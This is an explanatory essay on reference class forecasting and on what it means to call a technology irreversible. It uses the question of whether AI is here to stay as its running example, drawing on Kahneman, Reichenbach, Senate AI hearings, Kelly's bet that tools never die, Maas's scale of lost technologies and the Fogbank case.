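# Is AI here to stay? Choosing reference classes for claims that a technology is irreversible

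## What a reference class is, and why forecasts about AI turn on it

Reference class forecasting is a way of predicting how something will turn out by counting how similar things turned out before. The similar past cases are the reference class, and the share with a given outcome is the base rate. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a city closed within a year, the base rate is 30 percent, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about a restaurant that opened there yesterday would give it a 30 percent chance of closing within a year.

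People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason this way without doing the counting. Someone who thinks AI cannot be undone will bring up the printing press or the car, while someone who expects it to fade will bring up the metaverse, the virtual world that technology companies promoted heavily in the early 2020s. Each has picked a reference class, and that choice largely determines the forecast.

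### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the method's foundations in the 1970s, in their work on errors of judgment. They noticed that planners usually consider a project's own goals, staff and likely obstacles, and imagine how the work will go. This was later called the inside view. A planner who takes the outside view instead asks what happened to other projects of the same kind.

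Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, breaks the method into three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. The forecaster then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how many projects finished, how late they were, and how much they cost. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution, which in practice means moving the original guess toward the class average and widening the range around it.

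Kahneman's own example is a team he belonged to in Israel that was writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. Each member separately estimated how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, was then asked how comparable teams had fared from this stage on. He said that about 40 percent had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the textbook. In a 2023 podcast interview, excerpted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman told the story again and admitted that he "idiotically" failed to act on the expert's answer.

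The expert's reply contains all three steps. The class is other curriculum teams, and the distribution is 40 percent failures with the rest finishing in seven to ten years. He rated this team "slightly below average", so its chance of finishing was a little under 60 percent. He already knew all this when he wrote down his own guess. But the numbers came from one man's memory, and one team's finishing cannot show whether 40 percent was right. Flyvbjerg also reports an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. Researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and that group's ratings were 20 percent lower but still too high.

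Flyvbjerg's evidence from construction helps explain why inside views go wrong. Over 70 years of records, projects kept costing more than forecast, and the errors did not shrink. If bad data had caused the errors, they would have scattered evenly around zero and shrunk as methods improved. Flyvbjerg instead blames optimism and deliberate understatement by people who wanted their projects approved. He also concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent and that a suitable class is hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and both weaknesses apply to AI.

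### The reference class problem

Even with good records, a forecast depends on the choice of reference class. Flyvbjerg gives the average cost overrun as 44.7 percent for rail projects, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads. Suppose a city budgets $1 billion for a railway tunnel, which could reasonably go in either of the first two classes. The forecast cost is about $1.45 billion if the tunnel is classed as a rail project and about $1.34 billion if it is classed with bridges and tunnels.

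*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes an example of the difficulty from Hans Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949). We want the probability that a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis will die. Men of forty and tuberculosis patients die at different rates, and he belongs to both groups, along with many others. For Reichenbach, probability is a frequency within a class, so the man has no single probability of dying until someone chooses the class.

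Reichenbach thought it obvious that a forecaster should use the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. For a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, that works only if the records include enough similar patients. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that statistical tools can reduce the problem for a forecaster who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A hospital with thousands of patients can see where its forecasts fail and correct them, but anyone forecasting the fate of AI has only one case.

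In the 2023 interview, Kahneman advised looking at several reference classes and, if their statistics differ, doing "some more thinking". For AI they differ a great deal, because the two popular stories about it are based on very different historical cases.

### The genie

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted passages from the 15 hours of testimony by theme. She found that industry witnesses kept saying, and senators accepted, that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that AI is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance American values. Leach is an open critic of the industry, and she overstates its presence a little. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, so the share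 is about half.

The best-known statement of the second idea came from William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who testified in September 2023 that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he argues that researchers have published the algorithms, anyone can send the software across the world in a moment, and many of the tools and models are open source. He also says that no country or company controls a chokepoint, and that other nations will build AI with or without American parts. These are decent reasons to think that the know-how will survive, but much weaker reasons to think that people will keep using AI, since a published algorithm can outlive every product built on it.

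Leach argues that senators absorbed this way of thinking and that it discouraged them from trying to slow the technology. Senator Cory Booker used the same image as Dally, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI development to a gold rush and doubted that a pause would happen. The transcripts support her on the pause. At the U.S. Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Booker said "Nobody's pausing", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed, although he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

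The transcripts fit the rest of her account less well. Booker used the genie image in that May hearing, four months before Dally testified, so he cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony, though the idea was not new and may have reached him from the industry in some other way. Blumenthal opened the September hearing by promising that "there will be regulation", and he and Senator Josh Hawley had already drafted a plan to license companies doing high-risk AI development. He also warned against letting "this horse get out of the barn", which suggests he thought AI could still be controlled. The senators seem to have thought that AI could not be halted but could be regulated. Marcus told Booker that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", meaning that being unable to recall today's systems does not settle what happens with later ones.

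Leach also objects that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable and, in the same hearings, warned that heavy regulation would stall it. Those two claims conflict if both are about the whole world. Dally's claims are consistent, because he said that AI would go ahead somewhere and that the United States could lose its lead.

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) argues against the inevitability claim. He calls it technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people start working on it, and points out that companies selling AI gain when customers believe it. His counterexample is the smartphone. Phones and social media came to seem permanent, but then evidence of harm to teenagers appeared, and school districts across the United States began banning phones. This precedent is narrower than he suggests, because the bans changed where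 children may use phones, while phones themselves stayed in mass use. His argument works better against the claim that nobody can restrict AI than against the claim that AI will last.

### One more hyped technology

The rival story puts AI in a line of technologies that companies oversold. Talking Points Memo's *Remember the Metaverse?* makes the comparison with the metaverse in its title, and its subtitle adds that the industry's hunger for a next big thing is older than AI. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, gives a more careful version: "A.I. isn't vaporware. But the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is." (Vaporware is a product that is announced but never delivered.) Karpf accepts that the present tools work but doubts the future their makers promise, so his view is compatible with AI being here to stay.

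Karpf also objects to how people use the word "AI". Until about 2022, he writes, they tended to call what computers could already do "machine learning" and keep "AI" for what computers could not do yet. Now "AI" covers both. He cites a *New York Times* essay from October 2025 in which the writer A.J. Jacobs tried to avoid AI for 48 hours and found that he had to give up email, because Gmail filters spam with machine learning. A forecast that AI is here to stay is almost certainly right if "AI" includes spam filters, but that is no evidence that chatbots will last.

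### Transformationalists and skeptics

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that experts who disagree about AI's future disagree mainly about how technology changes over history, and that knowing how the systems work will not settle the matter. The paper asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, will transform society. Whether AI will last is a different question, since a technology can stay in use for a century without transforming much. But each side reasons similarly about both questions, so the paper's classification of the camps still applies.

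Transformationalists believe that AGI is coming and will profoundly change society. Strong transformationalists consider this inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that a "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was more certain than the technical route to it. A decade later he attributed it to accelerating progress, machines that improve machines, and competition among people who want the advantage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil concedes that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-curve, but argues that each successor climbs more steeply, so the total grows exponentially, a pattern he traces back to the Big Bang. Weak transformationalists consider the change only likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he guarantees neither.

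Skeptics doubt that AI can or will live up to these expectations. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-run forecasts but dispute the speed or the model. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the curve takes to flatten. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the data so far cannot settle the dispute, and each man relies on the kind of growth he considers normal. Modis has also made a wrong forecast with an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off around 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent and rising. Strong skeptics reject long-run forecasting itself. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that such predictions mean much, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate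 of AI's effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement about AI forecasts to three questions they say science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will outpace, match or fall behind the bottlenecks that slow it. They set aside too much of the evidence. Some of what they cite for the skeptics is measurement, such as an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They also cite Acemoglu's view that systems trained on human behavior will not outdo humans, which is an engineering claim that a better system can refute. But Kurzweil and Modis could agree on every measurement to date and still disagree about which part of the past the present resembles, and Fisher and Severini are right that science cannot settle that disagreement.

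Base rates help only the weak camps, because a strong transformationalist already puts the probability at one and a strong skeptic declines to give a number. Fisher and Severini add a complication that doesn't arise when forecasting for curriculum teams or tunnels. If powerful competitors believe AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it, and their belief could be a large part of what makes it inevitable.

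### Two classes, two probabilities

How likely is generative AI, which produces text, images and code, to be in wide use twenty years from now?

One forecaster starts from the hype cycle, the consultancy Gartner's chart of technologies as they move from excitement through a "trough of disillusionment" to ordinary use. In August 2024, Gartner placed generative AI just past the peak of expectations, with the trough next (Gartner 2024). The Economist used Gartner's data to estimate that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not recover. On that basis, the forecaster gives generative AI a 40 percent chance of recovering if it falls into the trough.

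Another forecaster starts with how widely AI is used. Leach cites a McKinsey survey that found around 78 percent of businesses using AI for at least one purpose, so this forecaster's class is technologies that most businesses had already adopted. If, hypothetically, 19 of every 20 such technologies were still in wide use two decades later, the forecaster would put the chance that AI will be at 95 percent.

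The two forecasters can know the same facts about AI, count correctly, and still disagree, because generative AI belongs to both classes, just as Reichenbach's patient belonged to both of his. To defend 40 percent, the first would have to show that the technologies on Gartner's chart had roughly as many users when they fell as generative AI has now. The second would have to show that the McKinsey figure, which covers all AI, holds for generative AI.

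## What it means to call a technology irreversible

The 40 percent and 95 percent forecasts for generative AI were both estimates of the chance that people would still use it widely in twenty years. People who call a technology irreversible often mean something else. William Dally's argument about the genie, for instance, was mostly about know-how.

### Five senses

An irreversibility claim is a statement that a technology will not or cannot be undone, and it can mean at least five different things.

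In its weakest sense, calling a technology irreversible means that people will always know how to make it. Enthusiasts have rebuilt the trireme, the oared warship of ancient Athens, although no navy has wanted one for many centuries. A stronger claim is that people will keep making it. Carbon paper meets that standard, since manufacturers were still making it in 2011, long after photocopiers and printers had taken over most of its work.

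A claim that a technology will stay in mass use is much harder to satisfy. Engineers and students once relied on slide rules, but nearly all of them later switched to electronic calculators.

Other people mean that a technology will be hard to restrict by law. The incandescent bulb was the main source of indoor light for more than a century, but it is now disappearing because governments demand more efficient lighting, according to *Extinct*, a Places Journal essay on vanished objects.

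Finally, some people mean that a technology's effects will last whether or not anyone still uses it. Nuclear explosions spread enough radioactive material that steel made after 1945 carried traces of it. Physicists who needed particle detector shielding with very little radioactivity sought older steel, much of it from sunken battleships. Dismantling nuclear bombs does not remove the traces from steel that is already contaminated.

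A technology can be irreversible in one sense but not in another. Knowledge of how slide rules work has lasted, but their mass use ended decades ago. A forecaster who calculates what share of the same group of old technologies proved irreversible will therefore get close to 100 percent in some senses and far less in others.

### The bet

In early 2011 Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, claimed on American public radio that no species of technology had ever gone "globally extinct". His interviewer, the science correspondent Robert Krulwich, replied that he could find a counterexample in half an hour. NPR's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011) reports that he tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars, Paleolithic hammers, and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 Montgomery Ward mail-order catalog, and that people were still making all of them.

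Krulwich took Kelly to mean that for any tool people have ever manufactured, someone is still making new ones, and this became the test of whether a technology survives. Physics Today's *Is technology immortal?* (2011) states the bet the same way. A single maker anywhere is enough, but museum pieces and old machines that still run do not count.

Krulwich asked his audience for help and got about 2,500 suggestions. He set aside inventions that may never have existed outside a patent office, such as a device that tipped its wearer's bowler hat, and settled on three finalists (Krulwich, 2011, *Krulwich Wonders*). The radium suppository, sold early in the twentieth century to restore men's vigor, represented products that turned out to be too dangerous to make. The Roman corvus, a bridge that a warship dropped onto an enemy deck for soldiers to cross, represented devices that suited only their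 own time. The magnetic memory of a 1950s Seeburg jukebox represented parts that lost their purpose when the product around them changed. Kelly answered the same afternoon, and Krulwich conceded.

This is decent evidence about production. Readers nominated the things they thought most likely to be dead, which should have made the test harder for Kelly than a random sample. *Technologies Don't Die* (2011), a blog post, concluded that Krulwich and his listeners had found only trivial examples of dead technology. Its author had met similar disbelief after arguing that digital file formats were not becoming obsolete.

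The judging was generous, though. In one summary of the claim, Krulwich allowed Kelly to produce the invention "or something very much like it", and almost any technology would count as surviving under a loose enough reading of "like it". People also couldn't nominate a technology that the whole world has forgotten.

The result is almost no evidence of mass use. All the 1895 farm tools in Krulwich's six pages, which were built for hands and horses, were still in production 116 years later, so their base rate for production is 100 percent. Krulwich did not count how many were still in common use, but American farmers had long since moved to tractors, so the share must be far lower. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly accepts that old technology is often obsolete and survives only in small-time use, as with hand spinning in Bolivia and vinyl record collecting. By his test, AI would count as surviving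 if a few hobbyists were still building chatbots in 2036.

### How know-how gets lost

Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who made an online chart of inventions called the Historical Tech Tree, reaches a similar conclusion about know-how. He went through the usual examples of lost technology and found that most were hoaxes, feats of unusual skill, or things that modern engineers can match. He argues that useful technology is hard to lose because people write it down and others can take apart and copy surviving examples. He thinks technology is mostly lost when nobody cares enough to preserve it, or when one inventor or army keeps it too secret. He makes an exception for small, isolated societies, which have lost useful tools.

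The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas tests this argument in *Technically Lost* and grades the ways a technology can be lost. His scale starts at minus one, for technologies that nobody ever had.

| Grade | Name | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Memory mirage | The technology never worked or never existed, like Archimedes' heat ray |
| 0 | Memetically fragile | People make and use it, but its supply chain or unwritten skills could easily break |
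| 1 | Obsolete | Something newer has mostly replaced it, but people still make and use a few |
| 2 | Senescent | Nobody makes it, but restarting would be trivial |
| 3 | Withered | The theory survives, but restarting would mean slowly rebuilding skills or factories |
| 4 | Prodigal | People lost it and later rediscovered it, like Roman concrete |
| 5 | Obsolete enigma | Nobody knows exactly how it worked, but other methods now match it, as with Greek fire |
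| 6 | Exhausted resource | A material it needs has run out |
| 7 | Genuine loss | Nobody knows how to make it |
| 8 | "Dark matter" loss | Nobody remembers that it existed |

On this scale, Kelly and Fortier-Dubois were defending different claims. Kelly's claim requires every technology to be at grade 1 or below, because his test was whether someone still makes it. Fortier-Dubois's claim allows any number of technologies at grade 2, because people can still make them. One of Maas's examples of a retired technology is an explosive that Americans put in coffins in the 1880s to deter grave robbers. If nobody makes these today, Kelly was wrong about production, but Fortier-Dubois is still right about know-how.

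After his search, Maas lists only one invention as lost, never recovered and never equaled: the Electronium, an early electronic machine that composed music. He could have added a second, his own example of grade 7, which is the method the nineteenth-century Italian Girolamo Segato used to turn corpses to stone.

But temporary losses were common, and some lasted for centuries. The cities of the Indus Valley had large-scale sanitation that no one matched until the Romans, some 2,500 years later. The Royal Navy adopted lemon juice against scurvy by 1799, replaced it with an ineffective substitute in 1860, and forgot what had made the cure work until researchers rediscovered it in the early 1900s. So it is close to certain that someone will eventually have the know-how again, but less certain that there will be no gap.

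### Fogbank and the F-1

Such gaps still occur despite modern record-keeping. Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead the Navy carries on submarine missiles. But it "had lost knowledge" of how to make the material, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The agency had kept few records when it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all of the staff who understood the process had retired or left. It had also dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

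In 2000 the agency considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to produce, but dropped it because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It opened a new plant about a year late, and in March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency program called Code Blue did not solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and the trouble cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute.

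The agency disputed part of this account, denying that it had forgotten the recipe in a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had needed to build a new production line from scratch after closing the old one in the early 1990s, and conceded that losing experienced staff had made this harder. If that is right, the case is a stronger warning against relying on written records, because the agency had the recipe and still could not make usable Fogbank on schedule.

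Still, the agency reported successful production from spring 2008, about fifteen years after the shutdown. The extra $69 million was a little over 2 percent of the W76 program's estimated cost that year. Production has proved less durable than the knowledge. Jacobson (2015), in *Purification Facility Remains Shutdown After Chemical Spill*, reported that the plant had closed again after a spill in December 2014 and that a federal spokesman could give no date for restarting it.

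Sixty-five F-1 engines flew between 1967 and 1973 on the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Maas writes that NASA had to re-engineer the F-1 almost entirely in 2013, even though the blueprints were still on file. The 1960s engineers had designed it by building, testing and changing each part until it was good enough. They built each engine by hand, with quirks that nobody wrote down, and did not fully understand some of the engine's behavior.

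Maas is right about the blueprints but overstates what NASA did. Its engineers got an old component to fire, but did not build a new F-1. NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* describes a test firing of the gas generator, which powers the engine's fuel pumps. NASA took the parts from museums and displays, as *Blast from the Past* (2013) reports. Some came from an engine meant for Apollo 11 that had failed a test and spent years at the Smithsonian. The Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket* describes young engineers learning to handle propellants that NASA had not used since before the space shuttle. Maas lists the engine among technologies that people lost and then recovered, but it fits his "withered" grade better.

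Maas concludes from these cases that four conditions make a modern technology easy to lose: secrecy, design by trial and error, dependence on unwritten skill or custom-made parts, and a period of neglect. He is struck by how fast the loss can happen, sometimes in barely more than a decade.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, meet some of these conditions. The leading developers keep much of their training method secret and find a good deal of what works by experiment. A saved model is also a little like the museum engine, because people can run it on a suitable computer without learning how to train another. But the skill is much more widespread than it was for Fogbank, which had one maker and one customer. Many teams in several countries train language models and publish at least some of what they learn. All of them would have to stop for years before the know-how decayed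 as Fogbank's did.

### Product, firm, method or field

The bet also depended on what Kelly and Krulwich counted as one technology. Kelly's original claim was about a "species of technology", but according to Techdirt's *Do Tools Ever Die Off?*, he went on to bet on any tool at all. He should have lost if the F-1 engine counts as a technology, because nobody makes F-1 engines, but he wins easily if the technology is the liquid-fuel rocket engine, of which the F-1 was one model.

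A claim about AI can concern a product such as ChatGPT, a firm such as OpenAI, a method such as the large language model, or the whole field. Broader units are more likely to survive, because a method lasts as long as anyone still uses it in any product. Suppose ten chatbot products each have a 10 percent chance of lasting until 2036, and each survives or fails independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them lasts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real products share suppliers, customers and laws, so they tend to fail together, and the chance would lie between 10 and 65 percent.

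The more broadly a technology is defined, the less likely governments are to restrict it. Britain outlawed the Invacar, a three-wheeled vehicle for disabled drivers, over safety and cost, but did not outlaw cars. People can therefore make AI look permanent by defining it broadly, or fragile by pointing to particular products and companies.

A company's failure may have little effect on the use of its technology. Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. In October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy". In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said in "Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction" (December 2026) that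 the service would keep running. The product may well survive under a new owner, and people still use chatbots from other companies.

A company's exit matters when nobody else has its know-how. When Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008, the exact chemistry was effectively lost, and a group called the Impossible Project had to re-engineer the film. No AI company is the only one that knows how to build large language models. A bankruptcy is therefore evidence about AI companies, and failed companies are the wrong reference class for forecasting whether large language models will last.

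### Does replacement count as reversal?

Most technologies that lose their users lose them to something newer. Places Journal gives the examples of the slide rule, replaced by the calculator, and the film camera, replaced by the smartphone. The base rate depends heavily on whether such replacements count as reversals. Imagine a class of 20 once-common technologies, of which 12 are still in wide use, 5 have been replaced by something that does the same job, and 3 have been dropped with no replacement. The survival rate is 60 percent if replacement counts as a reversal and 85 percent if it does not.

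For claims about whether AI will last, replacement by a successor should not count as reversal. People who want AI undone usually object to what it does, such as taking over human work or flooding the internet with text, and a better system that did the same things would not satisfy them. Ray Kurzweil's exponential trend also continues from one technology to its successor. A technology is therefore entrenched if its mass use has lasted for decades, or until a successor did the same job.

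There is a reasonable objection to this. As Places Journal points out, a new model often does the job quite differently, and the skills and habits that went with the old one disappear. Someone who made a living repairing film cameras would say that something had ended. For claims about a particular product or method, replacement does count as the end. The rule is also easy to abuse, because almost anything has a successor if the job is described vaguely enough. It only works if the forecaster defines the job in advance. For generative AI, the job is producing text, images, code and the like on request. A system built on a new principle that did this would count as a successor, but a search engine that only returned links would not.

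A return to an older technology counts as a reversal. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, stopped flying in 2003, and its passengers went back to slower jets.

### Three questions for 2036

To test the claim that AI is here to stay, a forecaster needs questions with a date and a rule for settling them. Effects are the one sense that hardly needs a question, because AI has already had some that nobody can take back, and "will its effects last?" is almost bound to be answered yes unless it names a particular effect. The other senses can be covered by three questions, each resolved on 31 December 2036:

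1. Does the ability to train and run large language models survive?
2. Do at least 500 million people use generative AI every week?
3. Has any G20 country had a general ban on public chatbots in force for a year?

The question about training combines know-how and production. It resolves yes if, during 2036, at least one organization trains from scratch and runs a new model at least as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023. A successor that does the same job also counts. The question requires a demonstration because confidence that something can be done again is a poor guide. Before the trouble with Fogbank, the NNSA had written in a review of an earlier warhead that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

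The question about use counts each person once, however many accounts or services they use. A person counts if they knowingly ask a system to produce something at least once in a typical week of the last three months of 2036. Reading an unrequested AI-written summary or having a spam filter does not count. The threshold is about 6 percent of the world's likely population in 2036, so generative AI could meet it even if it disappointed most of its investors.

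A yes to the question on legal restriction counts against irreversibility. Only the G20's 19 member countries count, not the European Union or the African Union. A ban is general if it forbids anyone to offer the adult public a chatbot that generates its own answers, anywhere in the country. Bans that cover only children, schools or government offices do not qualify, nor do bans on one company's product, or on foreign chatbots where domestic ones remain legal. The ban must last twelve consecutive months before the end of 2036, and it still counts if the government later lifts it.

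## How to choose a reference class

A forecaster answering any of the three questions for 2036 needs past technologies to count, and there is no agreed list. Someone asking whether 500 million people will still use generative AI every week could count digital services, office machines, inventions that set off an investment boom, or everything in a museum of technology. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have proposed rules for choosing among such classes, but most of the rules work well with thousands of past cases and poorly with a dozen.

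### The narrowest class

Hans Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but it fails if the forecaster narrows the class too far. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die this year. Roth and Tolbert point out that if the insurer includes only people identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty.

The rule also gives no answer when a case belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert borrow an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger, in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 pay. Ten people there are boy scouts, 9 of whom pay, and 3 are Canadians, 2 of whom pay. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 1 percent based on the crowd, 90 percent based on the scouts and 67 percent based on the Canadians. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could settle such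 a case and that the forecaster should collect more data on the overlap between the classes.

Alfred is the only person in both classes here, but we can still work out that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if the groups didn't overlap. Only ten people paid, so at least one of them is both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. This looks like an accident of the example, but overlapping classes can together provide information that a forecaster loses by picking just one.

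Like Alfred, generative AI belongs to more than one reference class. Most businesses have tried it, and it attracted enormous investment before it made much profit. Railways and the internet might be the only other technologies that fit both descriptions, and two cases are too few for a base rate.

### Close cases or many cases

Suppose a forecaster finds four past technologies that closely resemble generative AI, three of which lasted, and a looser class of 200 technologies, 90 of which lasted. The base rates are 75 percent and 45 percent.

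The standard error measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the rate in the population it came from. For a rate p from n cases, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which gives about 0.22 for the four close cases and about 0.035 for the 200 loose ones. A different outcome in one of the four close cases would have changed their base rate to 50 or 100 percent, while a different outcome in one of the 200 would have changed theirs by only half a percentage point.

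But the standard error measures only the error due to chance. The loose class may also have the wrong rate for a technology like generative AI, however many cases it contains, which statisticians call bias. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the standard error squared. If the four close cases have no bias, the 200 loose ones give the better forecast on average as long as their bias is below about 0.21. So if the true chance for technologies like generative AI is between a quarter and two thirds, the loose class is the better choice.

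Unfortunately, the forecaster can estimate that bias only from the close cases, and there are only four. A common compromise is shrinkage, which moves the 75 percent estimate part of the way toward 45 percent.

### Features that predict the outcome

Narrowing a reference class helps only if the feature that narrows it is relevant to the outcome. Roth and Tolbert retell a story by the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so race did predict who worked there. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so anyone who looked at his clothes would have learned nothing more from his race.

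The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts choose reference classes by how well their features predict the outcome. Courts face this choice when, for example, two sides value the same house by comparing it with different sets of houses. Cheng treats it as a problem of model selection, which statisticians already know how to handle. Each feature added to a model improves its fit to past data, but after a while the added features fit only chance patterns. A selection criterion therefore penalizes each extra feature. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, one of the most widely used, keeps a feature only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than one.

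A forecaster can try this on the 204 invented technologies. One model gives all of them the same chance of lasting, 93 in 204 or about 46 percent. Another gives the four close cases a 75 percent chance and the rest 45 percent. The second model fits better, but it raises the log-likelihood by only 0.73, so the criterion favors a single class. If 30 of 40 close cases had lasted, the rise would have been 6.2, and the criterion would have favored separate classes.

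Cheng's proposal suits a trial because a judge only has to say which of two offered classes is better, though both may be poor. The proposal also needs a good number of cases with recorded features. For old technologies, a researcher usually has to fill in the features by hand, already knowing what happened to each technology. Anyone who tries enough features on a few dozen cases will also find some that fit by luck.

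A forecaster can include every case and give more weight to the similar ones. In 2012, Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer tested forecasts based on similar cases for private-equity investments and film revenues. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, object that the similar cases in that study were chosen subjectively, so the classes were likely to consist of cases that came easily to mind.

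The estimate also depends on how much weight the loose cases get. If each of the 200 loose cases counts one hundredth as much as a close one, the weighted survival rate is 65 percent. At one twentieth it is 54 percent, and at one fifth it is 48 percent. The counts don't determine which weight is right. With enough data, a forecaster could choose the weight that would have best predicted past outcomes, but four close cases are too few.

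### Yudkowsky's test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, distrusts most of the reference classes that people use in arguments about it. He says that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not present it as a base rate. In the experiments that gave the outside view its credibility, he says, the new case was the same kind of case as the earlier ones, as when people use how late they got their Christmas presents in past years to predict how late they will get them this year.

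The test rules out some popular comparisons, such as comparing generative AI to heavily promoted products that few people ever took up, like the metaverse and Google's smart glasses. Generative AI has hundreds of millions of users, so it lacks the feature those products share.

However, the test is easier to pass the more mixed the class is. The printing press, Concorde and the radium suppository have so little in common that generative AI is probably no further from any of them than they are from one another. They would pass as a reference class, but their base rate would be useless. The test can therefore show that a case doesn't belong in a closely matched class, but passing it doesn't make a class useful. The result also depends on which differences the forecaster counts, so the original problem remains.

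### Selection on the outcome

People who expect AI to last often put it among the general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, while those who expect it to fade call it a fad. Neither class can supply a base rate, because people apply both labels after they know what happened. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it has spread through most of the economy and kept improving, so every member of the class has lasted. A fad is by definition something people dropped.

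Reference classes such as "general-purpose technologies" and "fads" select on the outcome, because historians assign these names after they know which technologies lasted. Suppose 100 technologies spread quickly in their first five years and 60 of them lasted. Historians later call 30 of those 60 general-purpose technologies, and they call 25 of the 40 that vanished fads. The survival rate is 100 percent for general-purpose technologies and zero for fads. But a forecaster looking at a new technology in its fifth year cannot know which name it will get, so the forecaster can use only the class of all 100, which has a base rate of 60 percent.

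Members of the class must therefore be chosen by features that people could see at the time of the forecast, such as the share of adults using the technology, whether users pay for it, how many firms make it, and whether its price is falling. For generative AI in late 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, a fair class would be every technology that had as many users after four years, including any since forgotten.

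The main difficulty is including forgotten technologies, because most lists of technologies come from people's memories. The 2,500 suggestions that Robert Krulwich collected for his bet would be a very poor sample for estimating how often tools die out, because his audience was trying to think of ones that had.

A forecaster may still leave out cases for reasons that don't depend on how they ended. The main example is premodern societies, which supply several of the cases in Matthijs Maas's catalog of lost technologies. Leaving them out can greatly change the estimated rate of loss. If 10 of 40 premodern technologies were lost and 1 of 60 modern ones, the rate is 11 percent with the premodern cases and under 2 percent without them.

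A forecaster can fairly leave out premodern cases because few people held the know-how and nobody had printed it, which were both visible beforehand, but not because those societies kept losing things. The date itself doesn't matter. Fogbank, which had a single maker and poor records, is closer to Greek fire than to most modern products. Large language models have many makers, so ancient losses are weak evidence about whether people will still be able to train them in 2036. They are even weaker evidence about whether the models will have 500 million weekly users, since the ancient world had nothing much like a consumer service.

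### Classes chosen by algorithm

Company accounts are unusually good for testing rules for choosing reference classes, because the records are long and the outcomes are numbers. Theising and colleagues used 303,628 yearly records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019, excluding finance and real estate, to forecast a firm's sales growth over the next one, three, five or ten years. Each forecast was a distribution of possible growth rates.

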